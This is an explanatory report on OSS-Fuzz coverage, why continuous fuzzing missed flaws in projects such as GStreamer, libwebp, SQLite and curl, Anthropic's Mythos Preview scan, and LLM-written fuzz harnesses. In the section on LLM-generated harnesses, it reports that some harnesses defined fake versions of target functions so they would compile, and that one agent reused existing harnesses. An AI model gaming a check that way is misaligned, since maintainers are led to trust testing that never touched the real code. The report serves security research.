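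A harness can also keep values from varying. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) examined harnesses from several automatic generators and found that many called functions without properly passing them the fuzzer's data. If a harness always asks the image library to resize a picture to 100 by 100 pixels, the first run covers the resizing code, but the fuzzer can never trigger a flaw that requires a width of zero.

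A coverage percentage counts a covered line the same way whether it ran once or millions of times. A dataset on Hugging Face lists lines from OSS-Fuzz coverage reports of May 2026. One line in the scientific data library HDF5 ran once, and one in the printing system CUPS ran three times. A line in the Qt library, which the archive library KArchive uses, ran 7.6 million times.

Shirai and colleagues provide some evidence on how often fuzzing finds flaws in code it had already covered. They matched 5,465 bug reports to coverage measurements. When a session found a bug, coverage had risen in 51.6% of cases, fallen in 27.9%, and stayed the same in 20.5%. In many of the unchanged cases, the fuzzer had probably executed the faulty code before, but not with the values or in the order needed to trigger the bug. The match is approximate because OSS-Fuzz records coverage once a day and developers may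 have changed the code in between.

### Limits on input size and running time

Some flaws can be triggered only by inputs too large for a fuzzer to try. According to GitHub, AFL caps inputs at 1 MB. An integer overflow in libxml2 (CVE-2022-40303) requires an input of more than 2 GB. On OSS-Fuzz, an input that large would use most of the 2.5 GB memory limit before the parser had allocated any memory of its own. Larger inputs also make the search harder, because there are 256ⁿ possible inputs of n bytes.

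Other flaws take too long to appear during fuzzing. GitHub puts the usual time limit for one input at 1 to 10 milliseconds. OSS-Fuzz allows more time, and Google treats a slow input as a bug only after about 25 seconds, but slow inputs reduce the number that can be tested. One processor core can run 86.4 million one-millisecond inputs a day, but only 8,640 that take ten seconds each. In an extreme case in Poppler, an attacker has to make a 32-bit counter wrap around to zero, which takes about 4.3 billion increments. The researcher's demonstration ran for 12 hours.

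Limits like these affect which flaws end up in a dataset. A typical entry comes with a small input that triggers the flaw quickly, which is convenient for running thousands of tests on AI systems. An AI system that reads the code could notice an overflow at 2 GB without running anything, but a test built from fuzzer reports will rarely include one.

### How coverage varies across enrolled projects

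Google offers money for exceeding 50% coverage, but only around a third of the C and C++ projects that Görz and colleagues studied had done so. Coverage is lower for single harnesses. In July 2025, Fuzz Introspector had results for 1,957 harnesses in 179 projects, and 1,665 of the harnesses (85%) had less than 30% coverage, the tool's threshold for classing a harness as blocked. A project can have higher coverage than any of its harnesses because different harnesses execute different code.

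The number of harnesses also varies widely. OpenSSL has 139, while the multimedia framework GStreamer had two and about 19% coverage when GitHub's researcher checked. The compression library bzip2 has much higher coverage, at 93.03%. OpenSSF reports that work with Fuzz Introspector brought bzip2 to 100% static reachability, so even a small library whose code is all statically reachable can have some code that doesn't run during fuzzing.

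*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) tested 100 human-written OSS-Fuzz harnesses, running each ten times for ten minutes with no saved inputs. Average line coverage was 17.7%. OSS-Fuzz can use inputs saved over years, so its own figures should be higher. The 17.7% average is closer to what a new harness achieves on its first day.

Projects with low coverage also produce fewer bug reports relative to how much their code changes. Görz and colleagues found that this rate rose with coverage up to about 50%, but they had too few projects above that level to see a clear pattern. Fuzzing-derived datasets therefore draw more heavily on projects with good harnesses, and a project with poor harnesses may contribute few entries even if its code has many flaws.

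Developers partly make up for low coverage by aiming their harnesses at the code most exposed to attack, which is why so many harnesses test parsers. But they sometimes misjudge the exposure. According to GitHub, people who fuzz media formats concentrate on decoding and pay less attention to encoding, as happened with the image-metadata library Exiv2. Encoders also process untrusted data when a website converts or shrinks its users' pictures.

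## Vulnerabilities that survived years of continuous fuzzing

Researchers sometimes find a serious flaw that OSS-Fuzz missed despite testing the project for years. It is often possible to work out why. No harness may have called the faulty code, the build may have left it out, or the fuzzer may have run it many times without the values that trigger the fault. The table lists six cases and the evidence for each explanation.

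| Software | Why fuzzing missed the flaws | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GStreamer | No harness for most of the code | About 19% coverage for the whole project |
| Exiv2 | Little fuzzing of the encoders | A researcher's explanation, without coverage figures |
| DjVuLibre | Library absent from the OSS-Fuzz build | GitHub's check of the libraries that OSS-Fuzz covers |
| SQLite | Build without an optional extension | Google's inspection of two harnesses |
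| libwebp | Code reached but flaw not triggered | Two existing harnesses crash when given the right file |
| FFmpeg | Code reached but flaw not triggered | Anthropic's figure of five million executions |

### Code that no harness called

GStreamer is the multimedia framework that Ubuntu uses to play videos and create thumbnails. OSS-Fuzz had tested it for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. GitHub attributes the missed vulnerabilities to the project's low coverage and to its having only two active harnesses.

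GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* lists 29 flaws. Twelve are out-of-bounds reads, eight are out-of-bounds writes, seven are null-pointer dereferences, one is a use of an uninitialised variable, and one is a use-after-free. OSS-Fuzz regularly reports all these kinds of error, so it would probably have recorded the flaws if it had triggered them.

The researcher found these vulnerabilities by fuzzing too, but with specially made input files. An MP4 video consists of nested boxes, each with a recorded size. If a fuzzer inserts a few bytes into an inner box, the recorded sizes of that box and every box around it become wrong. The researcher wrote a program that generated about four million small MP4 files from scratch, with correct sizes and some spare room for the fuzzer to alter. The same approach worked for MKV. The researcher's own fuzzer had previously missed some of the most interesting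 flaws, so a new harness with ordinary starting files might not have found them.

GitHub doesn't give coverage for the individual flaws. If they were spread evenly over GStreamer's code, five or six of the 29 would be in the 19% that OSS-Fuzz had already executed. The actual number could be quite different because the search covered only two sets of plugins in a framework with more than 300 modules.

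Exiv2, a library that reads and edits image metadata, is a less certain case. GitHub's Kevin Backhouse helped enrol it in OSS-Fuzz as part of security work that began in 2021, and OSS-Fuzz then found several vulnerabilities. Researchers have since reported others, including CVE-2025-26623 and CVE-2025-54080 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). GitHub attributes the misses to too little fuzzing of the encoders. Without coverage figures for the affected functions, we can't rule out that the harnesses ran the faulty code but failed to trigger the flaws.

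### Code that the build left out

Poppler, which displays PDF files in Ubuntu's document viewers, looks well tested by comparison, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Backhouse published an attack on one of those viewers, Evince, that exploits a critical flaw in a different library, DjVuLibre, and compromises a computer when its user opens a malicious file. DjVuLibre handles DjVu, a once-popular alternative to PDF for scanned documents.

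A better Poppler harness wouldn't have found this flaw, although GitHub discusses it under the heading of Poppler. Evince passes PDF files to Poppler and DjVu files to DjVuLibre, and Poppler doesn't call DjVuLibre. In the formula for a flaw's chance of entering a dataset, this one failed at the enrolment step because DjVuLibre wasn't enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, even though OSS-Fuzz was testing Evince's PDF code every day.

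Poppler dependencies that seem to lack instrumentation include FreeType, cairo and libpng, but GitHub doesn't name a flaw in them that fuzzing missed for this reason. FreeType also has its own OSS-Fuzz harnesses. The missing instrumentation probably matters most for flaws that appear only when Poppler calls a library in an unusual way.

Builds can also leave out part of a program. In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent developed by Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory error in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) investigated why fuzzing had missed it. The faulty function belongs to `generate_series`, an extension that produces a series of numbers as a table, and the OSS-Fuzz harness was built without that extension. An alternative harness included an older version of the function, which didn't have the flaw.

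SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release, so it did not survive years of fuzzing. It is included here because OSS-Fuzz could not have found it with that build, however long it had remained in the code.

### Code that ran without failing

Project Zero also tested whether fuzzing would have found the SQLite error with the extension enabled. The team checked that the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords, then ran the fuzzer AFL on SQLite's command-line program for 150 CPU-hours without finding the error. The team also tried giving AFL the keywords to insert into inputs, and concluded that it would find the error quickly only if it started from an input very similar to one that causes the crash.

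That is about six days on one processor core, a small effort compared with years of OSS-Fuzz. The team also acknowledges that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, because SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries before running them. Even so, the test suggests that enabling the extension would have removed only one of two obstacles.

A clearer case is CVE-2023-4863, a flaw that attackers had exploited in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, which Chrome and Safari use. In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of the fuzzer AFL++ ran a file that triggers the flaw through libwebp's seven existing harnesses. Two crashed, and AddressSanitizer reported the overflow. The project was enrolled in continuous fuzzing, the harnesses reached the code and the sanitizer could detect the fault, but the fuzzer had never produced the right input.

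SRLabs also tried to find such an input by fuzzing. To make the search easier, it instrumented only the functions on the path to the flaw and ran AFL++ in many configurations, some with context-sensitive coverage. Three days of fuzzing produced no crash. AFL++ found the flaw only after SRLabs gave it a file with two-thirds of the necessary data tables, and it still took about 40 hours. An earlier version of the article had reported success, but someone had accidentally included a partly corrupted file among the starting inputs.

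According to SRLabs, the fuzzer would have had to guess about 20 specific bytes with no feedback along the way. If only one value were correct for each byte, there would be 256²⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The odds improve if several combinations work, but not enough for more computing time to help. The chance of triggering this flaw, $P(T \mid E,R)$, is therefore practically zero.

SRLabs criticises how OSS-Fuzz runs its fuzzers, though it doesn't blame the service for missing the flaw. Each run lasts only a few hours, and with a large set of saved inputs, AFL++ can spend much of that time preparing. OSS-Fuzz then merges the results using libFuzzer, which distinguishes fewer kinds of coverage than AFL++. SRLabs estimates that each merge loses 10–20% of the coverage AFL++ gained. Such losses would particularly affect flaws that a fuzzer can reach only through a long series of small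 discoveries.

The oldest of the six flaws is in FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. They don't rate it as critical and think it would be difficult to exploit. FFmpeg has since patched it, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the project thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

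According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of a programme to secure important software, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. That is less testing than it sounds, because one processor core taking a millisecond per input gets through five million inputs in 83 minutes, and a video decoder may run the same line many times for a single file. Anthropic doesn't say which tools it counted or over what period. OSS-Fuzz started in 2016, so the line can have been continuously fuzzed for at most ten of the flaw's 16 years.

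The figure does show that fuzzing had covered the line, so a coverage report would have shown no gap there. Mythos Preview reads the source code, which a fuzzer does not do, to suggest where a flaw might be, and then runs the program to check. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000, found this flaw and several others. Datasets built from fuzzing leave out flaws like this one.

### How often fuzzing misses a vulnerability

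Researchers wrote about these six cases because fuzzing had failed, so the cases can't show how often it fails. Two of the six involved untriggered code, but that doesn't mean a third of all misses happen at that step. Which misses people find also depends on how they search. Writing new harnesses mostly uncovers flaws in code that the old harnesses didn't reach, while reading the source code can also uncover flaws in code that fuzzers have run millions of times.

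*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* started from harnesses instead of known flaws. It audited 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses in 70 C and C++ projects and found 53 defects, about one for every 11 harnesses. Maintainers confirmed 45 of these and had fixed 35 by the time of the paper. Some defects cause false alarms, for example when the harness itself mishandles memory, and others keep the fuzzer from reaching deeper code.

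Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs in the libraries they test. One had been in OpenSSL's DES cipher code for more than 25 years, even though OpenSSL has far more harnesses than most projects. Two bugs are few for that many repairs, so defective harnesses may explain only a small part of the bugs that fuzzing misses. The repaired harnesses could find more as they continue to run.

Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz*, collected 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports to test whether fuzzers find the same types of vulnerability that a project has had to fix before. They compared types using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of software flaw to which many CVE entries refer, and matched 31 of OSS-Fuzz's 80 crash types to at least one CWE type. They counted a fuzzer bug as a match if the same project had a CVE of that type, or of a broader type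 that includes it. Of the 18,794 fuzzer bugs in projects with suitable CVEs, 1,731 (9.2%) matched, a percentage that is easy to mistake for the share of vulnerabilities that fuzzing finds.

This figure measures only the share of fuzzer bugs whose types resemble those of published vulnerabilities. Suppose a project has 100 fuzzer bugs, ten of which are buffer overflows, and five CVEs, all of them buffer overflows. The share is 10% whether the fuzzer could have found all five CVEs or none of them. Keller and colleagues warn that finding one type of flaw in a project doesn't necessarily mean a fuzzer could have found a specific CVE of that type.

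The 9.2% match rate is also low partly because most fuzzer bugs aren't vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz had classed only 21% of the bugs in the study as security-related. If the same share applies to the 18,794 bugs and all the matches were security bugs, about 44% of the security bugs would have matched.

The study lists 41 broad classes of weakness that appear in the projects' CVEs, and only five of them match any fuzzer bugs. A few types outside these classes, such as use of freed memory, also match. The classes without a match include improper authentication, missing encryption and race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. But the matching, which Keller and colleagues call subjective, seems to have missed some types. For example, they list excessive use of resources as a class without fuzzer bugs, although OSS-Fuzz reports inputs that take too long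 or use too much memory.

Keller and colleagues also found that OSS-Fuzz reports became less frequent over time in 532 of 562 projects. Much of this decline comes from clearing a backlog of older bugs. Of the bugs whose origin they could trace, 47% were already in the code when fuzzing began, and without those, only 51.9% of projects showed a decline. Reports can also become rarer because the fuzzer has run out of flaws it can trigger, even if others remain. Project Zero thinks AFL may have reached this point with SQLite after years of success.

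Another problem with comparing fuzzer bugs to CVEs is that if fuzzing catches a bug before a release, the developers can fix it without anyone requesting a CVE. The CVEs of a well-fuzzed project will therefore include a disproportionate number of flaws that fuzzing missed. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of software for running code in isolation, likewise calls such CVEs a biased sample.

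Researchers could measure reachability directly by taking a random sample of CVEs in enrolled projects, rebuilding the harnesses as they were before each fix, and running them on an input known to trigger the flaw. A crash would show that the code was within reach and the fuzzer lacked only the input. The flaw was probably out of reach if no harness crashed. No published study appears to have done this, although SRLabs did the equivalent for one CVE in libwebp.

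Even 100 CVEs would give a useful estimate. If harnesses crashed for 40 of them, the true share of reachable flaws would probably lie between 30% and 50%. The main difficulty would be obtaining the inputs, because many vulnerability notices don't include one. Some inputs would also need converting to a format the harness accepts.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source projects

Anthropic's 2026 search of open-source software produced a much larger collection of flaws that earlier testing had missed. Anthropic's May update on the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. These figures exclude a separate test in which Anthropic ran the model on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories and graded the crashes it could cause.

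Most of the 23,019 candidates are unconfirmed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produces, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms then try to reproduce some of them. The table compares the May counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* with the November counts from Anthropic (2026). The November column also includes findings by other Claude models.

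| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. The 94.2% applies only to those and may not hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that seem serious, and Echo, a software security company cited by Help Net Security, thinks the reviewed findings probably weren't a random sample.

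Bugs counted as "valid" also aren't necessarily new or important. They include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because the affected code isn't normally reachable. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so not all of them are confirmed findings.

The figures for serious flaws also shrink. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of them, found 1,587 valid and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic projected from this that the full set would contain nearly 3,900 such flaws, again assuming that the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

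Claude's highest severity ratings are its least reliable. By November, the firms had agreed exactly with Claude's rating for 88% of 1,868 findings, but they had confirmed only 170 of the 302 that Claude rated critical. Help Net Security compared Claude's ratings for 27 findings with CVEs to those of maintainers and independent scorers. Claude had overstated the severity of 13, including seven of the eight it rated critical. Severity often depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker already has, which the source code may not show.

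The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data seemed "fishy", since maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details. There is more to check now, because the number of patched flaws has risen more than sixfold since May, to 629, and Anthropic publishes details of individual flaws once their disclosure period ends. The patched flaws are still only 12% of those reported, but they are the firmest evidence that the scan finds real problems. They understate the number of real flaws because patches take time.

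It is harder to say how many of these flaws OSS-Fuzz should have found. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects by November but doesn't say which were enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. The published list includes memory errors in ImageMagick, expat and OpenSSL, all of which OSS-Fuzz tests. It doesn't show when those errors first appeared or whether a harness could reach the faulty code in any of the three projects.

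Some of the other flaws wouldn't have caused a crash in any harness. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that the cryptography library wolfSSL would accept, which could let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Its developers have patched the flaw. Like the login flaw in the invented router, it involves no misuse of memory, so fuzzing could have revealed it only if the harness included a special check.

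The scan may also be biased towards memory errors. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer makes them easy to confirm. The published list includes other types, such as database injection and login bypasses. Still, an AI search that relies on sanitizers to confirm its findings will tend to miss some of the same flaws that a fuzzer does.

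Researchers could use the published records to study why fuzzing missed these flaws, since the records include steps for reproducing them. Running the relevant inputs through OSS-Fuzz's harnesses would distinguish flaws the harnesses couldn't reach from those they could reach but the fuzzer failed to trigger. This wouldn't give fuzzing's overall miss rate, because the model couldn't find flaws that OSS-Fuzz had already found and developers had fixed.

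## How harness reach changes over time

OpenSSL's 25-year-old DES bug came to light only after researchers repaired a harness. A fuzzing-derived dataset can include a flaw only if a working harness reaches it at some point between the flaw's introduction and its fix. If that overlap lasts $d$ days and the fuzzer has a chance $q$ of triggering the flaw on each of them, the chance of finding it is

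$$1-(1-q)^d$$

Suppose a flaw in the invented image library stays in the code for 500 days and $q$ is 0.5%. If the harness works the whole time, the fuzzer has a 92% chance of finding the flaw. If the harness is broken for 379 of those days, the chance falls to 45%. If the developers write the harness after someone has fixed the flaw, $d$ is zero. In reality $q$ isn't constant, but the example shows why the history of a project's harnesses matters as well as their current coverage.

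### A stable average with large exceptions

Görz and colleagues studied how harnesses age, using OSS-Fuzz data from October 2016 to October 2024. Their final sample has 342 C and C++ projects and 9,609 harness versions. They counted a new version whenever developers changed the harness code, treating changes less than three days apart as one, and tracked each version's coverage until the next change.

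On average, coverage declined only slightly during the first 36 weeks after a harness update, and the data beyond that are too sparse for a clear result. When time was replaced by the amount of code changed, a small decline appeared after about 75,000 changed lines. Some harnesses even gained coverage without an update, because developers had fixed a bug that was blocking the fuzzer or had added code that the harness already reached.

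However, about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and the share grew over longer periods. The average also leaves out harnesses that stopped building. In the 342 projects, 18.14% of daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. If average coverage were 40% on the other days, counting the missing days as zero would reduce it to about 33%. That figure would probably be too low, since faults in OSS-Fuzz itself caused some of the gaps. Many failures are also brief. Nourry and colleagues, whom Görz and colleagues cite, found that developers fix 80% of build failures within a day.

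Two reviewers examined 257 large, lasting drops in coverage to find their causes. In each, a project's monthly average fell by at least 5%. The table sorts 322 cases by cause, combining these drops with related cases from an earlier stage of the study.

| Cause | Cases | Effect on fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Very few saved inputs, or a sudden loss of them | 158 | Often a measurement error, but fuzzing may also be ineffective |
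| Outside code added to the report | 47 | None on the project's own code |
| New features that the harnesses don't cover | 29 | Old code still tested, new code mostly not |
| Some harnesses no longer build | 27 | Lost reach |
| Previously deleted code counted again | 23 | None, or an improvement |
| Mistakes in harness updates | 12 | Lost coverage |
| Faulty coverage reports | 6 | None |
| Stricter checks in the program | 4 | Code harder to reach |
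| Harness removed on purpose | 4 | Lost reach |
| Other or unclear | 12 | Varies |

Only 47 of the 322 cases clearly made it harder to test code that fuzzing had previously covered. Most of the others involve how OSS-Fuzz counts lines or measures coverage. But the selection misses slow declines, and Görz and colleagues expect that stricter checks often cause losses too small for their filter to catch.

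One of those stricter checks was in open62541, a library for communication between industrial machines. After a change to its message loop, the program stopped early whenever it received a certain type of message. Many of the fuzzer's saved inputs contained such a message before the interesting part, so they became much less useful even though nobody had changed the harness. In Little-CMS, a colour management library, the developers themselves caused the loss in late 2022 with a change meant to simplify the harness.

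OSS-Fuzz warned developers when a whole project failed to build, but not when a single harness disappeared. Görz and colleagues added warnings for missing harnesses and falling coverage to Fuzz Introspector. At the end of July 2025, 38 of 179 projects had at least one alert, and 37 of the alerts concerned a missing harness. Maintainers have to visit the project's overview page to see the alerts.

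### A year of ineffective fuzzing at curl

Fuzzing coverage of the download tool curl dropped from over 50% of lines to 6.62% on December 1, 2022. Nobody noticed for more than a year, until the security firm Trail of Bits began an audit in December 2023.

*cURL HTTP/3 Components Security Assessment* (Franco, López and Michaels, 2024) traces the drop to an OpenSSL upgrade. The new version installed one of its files in `lib64` instead of `lib`. curl's fuzzing scripts looked only in `lib`, so they built curl without the support for encrypted connections that the harnesses needed. The build still succeeded, and OSS-Fuzz kept running it. Coverage began to recover on December 15, 2023, after 379 days, and reached 48.83% by December 20. Görz and colleagues instead say that OpenSSL had stopped building and that the problem lasted until early 2024. The auditors' account is probably more reliable,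 since they wrote the fix and watched coverage return.

According to curl (2024), the repair didn't lead to a surge of bug reports, which the project took as a sign that its developers had made no serious mistakes in the meantime. However, the restored harnesses could only find flaws still in the code. If a developer had introduced a flaw in January 2023 and a user had reported it in June, OSS-Fuzz would probably have no record of it. curl is also a mature project that had already been through two security audits, so more flaws could go undetected during a similar gap in a less careful project.

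The audit found two further gaps. One harness configured curl to allow a list of protocols, some of which the build didn't support. curl rejected the list every time, so the harness never got past its setup. The build also left out HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, so the harnesses covered none of its code. Franco and colleagues wrote a harness that covered 30% of the lines in curl's module for QUIC, the transport protocol underneath HTTP/3, but none in the library that interprets HTTP/3 messages. They suspect encryption was the obstacle, because a fuzzer can't easily produce validly encrypted data. Several days of fuzzing found no failures.

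Small changes can also extend a harness's reach. Trail of Bits' *How we applied advanced fuzzing techniques to cURL* (2024) describes an earlier curl project in which engineers set additional curl options and supplied new starting files. These changes doubled line coverage of the code for HSTS, a feature that makes a client require encrypted connections.

### Why bugs arrive in bursts

A new harness often reaches code that nobody has fuzzed before, where the fuzzer can find bugs that have accumulated for years. Shirai and colleagues looked for this effect in about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, nearly all of which ran one session a day. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session. The share fell to 20% in the second session and 4.9% in the 26th, then settled at a median of 2.19%. Even at that rate, thousands of sessions produce many reports.

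Most of these later reports concern bugs that recent code changes introduced. Zhu and Böhme, whom Görz and colleagues cite, found that about 77% of the new bugs were regressions of this kind. A fuzzing-derived dataset therefore mixes old flaws, found when a project enrolled or gained a harness, with recent ones, found soon after the change that introduced them.

Bug discoveries still come in bursts after a project enrols. Ding and Le Goues plotted the running total of bugs for each project with more than 200, and many of the curves show long quiet periods followed by sudden jumps. They relate this pattern to how fuzzers search, since one input that passes a difficult check gives the fuzzer many new inputs to build on. ClusterFuzz strengthens the effect by assigning more machines to harnesses that are gaining coverage. They didn't test whether harness changes caused the jumps.

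Görz and colleagues compared the seven days before each of 6,411 harness updates with the seven days after. The number of bugs per changed line of code rose significantly, with a burst in the first few days. Average coverage hardly changed, whether measured as a percentage or in lines. Some updates may have helped by calling the same functions with more varied values.

The study also found that projects with more frequent harness updates had higher bug-finding rates. This result is weaker than it looks, because both rates are divided by the number of changed lines. If two projects each have ten harness updates and 50 bugs, but one has 10,000 changed lines and the other has a million, the first has 100 times the update rate and 100 times the bug rate. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence that updates help.

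Bursts also make it harder to date a flaw. Ding and Le Goues report a median of five days between a bug's introduction and its detection. But ClusterFuzz estimates when a bug appeared by running older builds, and a build from before the harness existed can't run the test. An old flaw that a new harness has just reached may therefore look recent. Anyone who uses these dates to select flaws newer than an AI model's training data could include old code by mistake.

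Pooled trends in coverage over time can also be misleading. Across the projects in Shirai and colleagues' study, median coverage rose almost steadily with the number of sessions (a rank correlation of 0.962, where 1 is a perfect match). Within individual projects, there was almost no correlation (a median of 0.006). One possible reason is that only long-enrolled projects have thousands of sessions, and they may have had better harnesses all along. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, the correlation was −0.99 because the code kept growing while the number of lines executed stayed nearly the same.

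### Harnesses written by language models

Researchers have tried to use large language models to spare maintainers the work of writing and updating harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how Google's system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, does this. Fuzz Introspector supplies the target function's definition, the header files that declare it, and examples of code that calls it. The model drafts a harness, and the system compiles it. If compilation fails, the model receives the error message and some relevant code, and tries again.

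Once the harness compiles, the system runs it briefly to check that it calls the target function, covers new code and doesn't crash because of its own mistakes. The system sends any problems back to the model and repeats the process until the harness passes or the attempts run out. Google has reported coverage gains in 272 projects and 26 new vulnerabilities from this work.

Yang and colleagues tested OSS-Fuzz-Gen and two similar systems on 85 functions from 29 C projects. They also compared how four language models performed with different information. The models produced a working harness for 42 to 50 of the functions when given only the function's declaration, and for 57 to 67 when given header files and examples of how other code calls the function. Sherpa, a system that leaves the whole process to an AI agent, produced working harnesses for only nine, partly because the agent often reused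 an existing harness instead of writing a new one.

More than ten of the 56 harnesses also contained made-up function definitions that helped them compile. If a harness defines its own version of the target function, the fuzzer tests that version instead of the library's. Yang and colleagues added a check for this, along with better tools for looking up code and sorting build errors. Their improved system succeeded on 87% of 65 C functions and 81% of 178 C++ functions within three attempts, and found 15 new vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

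QuartetFuzz, the system described in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, writes a harness for a whole feature, such as reading a PNG image, instead of a single function. Before fuzzing starts, an AI agent reads its own harness, guesses what might be wrong with it and writes inputs to expose the fault. When QuartetFuzz replaced 100 harnesses that people had written for OSS-Fuzz, its versions matched the originals' coverage to within two percentage points. They beat OSS-Fuzz-Gen's coverage by about seven to eight points. Harnesses of this quality are useful for code that has none, but they don't add much reach when they replace good human ones. FuzzAgent executed 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz's harnesses, which suggests that harnesses for many libraries could still reach more code.

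### More functions, but mostly the same kind of software

Most of this work extends fuzzing to more functions in projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests. Yang and colleagues took the functions for their experiments from enrolled projects, partly because these already have build files and human-written harnesses for comparison. QuartetFuzz also worked on Java and JavaScript projects, but OSS-Fuzz supports both languages. A generated harness normally has the same form as a human-written one, so it suits the same kinds of software and has the same limits.

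Automatic target selection may even narrow the range of flaws found. QuartetFuzz ranks possible targets by a "danger score", based on how many memory-unsafe operations their code can reach, and rejects any target that scores zero. This is sensible for a tool that relies on AddressSanitizer, but it could exclude a flawed login check because the code handles memory safely.

Other AI systems look for deeper flaws in code that harnesses already reach. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from Fuzz Introspector's map of the functions an existing harness can reach. Language models read these functions one at a time and describe suspicious code. Other agents then check that code and try to write an input that triggers a crash. The system found 36 of 40 flaws in C and C++ software from the final of AIxCC, a 2025 competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for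 AI security systems.

FuzzingBrain V2 also found new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, although the paper gives two totals: 29 in 12 projects and 41 in 19. This approach mainly raises the chance of triggering a flaw, $P(T \mid E,R)$, while new harnesses raise the chance that a flaw is reachable, $P(R \mid E)$. Neither changes which projects are enrolled. Like OSS-Fuzz, the system depends on sanitizers, since it counts a flaw only if one of them detects a repeatable crash.

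### False crashes

A harness can cause a crash that no real program would. For example, a C function may require text that ends in a zero byte, but the fuzzer's array usually doesn't end in one. If the harness passes the array on unchanged, the function reads past its end. AddressSanitizer then correctly reports an out-of-bounds read inside the library, although the mistake is in the harness. According to *SAFuzz* (2026), OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses often cause false crashes because they get such input requirements wrong.

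*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* cites earlier work in which up to 94% of crash reports were false. QuartetFuzz's checks stopped 44 false crashes from the harnesses it had generated. Developers then received 42 reports, of which they confirmed or fixed 29, rejected two and left 11 undecided. If each of the 44 false crashes had also become a separate report, at least 46 of the 86 reports, or more than half, would have been false.

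A brief trial run won't catch every such mistake, because the fuzzer may need hours to produce the input that exposes it. A harness that calls a library's internal functions directly can reach code that is hard to test from outside, but it can also bypass checks that protect those functions in normal use. A crash found this way matters to an attacker only if some public function can pass the same harmful values to the internal one.

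If a faulty harness runs on OSS-Fuzz, ClusterFuzz files its crashes automatically. If developers then repair the harness, the report can look like a fixed vulnerability. They may instead add a precautionary check to the library, and a dataset could then include that code change for a flaw that nobody could have exploited.

Maintainers have learned to be wary of such reports. When QuartetFuzz's developers contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses, 58% never replied, and the main concern among those who did was false alarms. This also affects the datasets. Researchers can run a generated harness on their own machines and report the bugs directly, but those bugs won't appear in OSS-Fuzz's tracker unless the service finds them too, which usually requires someone to add the harness to the project and maintain it.

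## From bug report to AI test task

A closed OSS-Fuzz report usually means developers have fixed a flaw, but someone may instead have changed the harness, or the crash may happen only some of the time. To build a dataset from these reports, researchers have to rebuild the old software and check whether the flaw was fixed. Mei and colleagues did this for ARVO, and CyberGym and several later AI tests take tasks from it.

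### From 10,440 reports to 6,138 entries

The ARVO team started with the reports that OSS-Fuzz had labeled as relevant to security, reproducible and fixed.

| Stage | Reports | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with all three labels | 10,440 | 100% |
| Left after removing false positives | 8,921 | 85% |
| Rebuilt and reproduced, in 311 projects | 6,138 | 59% |
| Reproduced and linked to a CVE | 221 | 2% |

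When the team couldn't reproduce a crash, it ran the stored input on OSS-Fuzz's archived copy of the program. If that copy didn't crash as expected either, the team counted the report as a false positive. Some of these crashes happened only occasionally, for example because they depended on timing. A dataset of repeatable crashes has to leave them out, but this also removes genuine race conditions.

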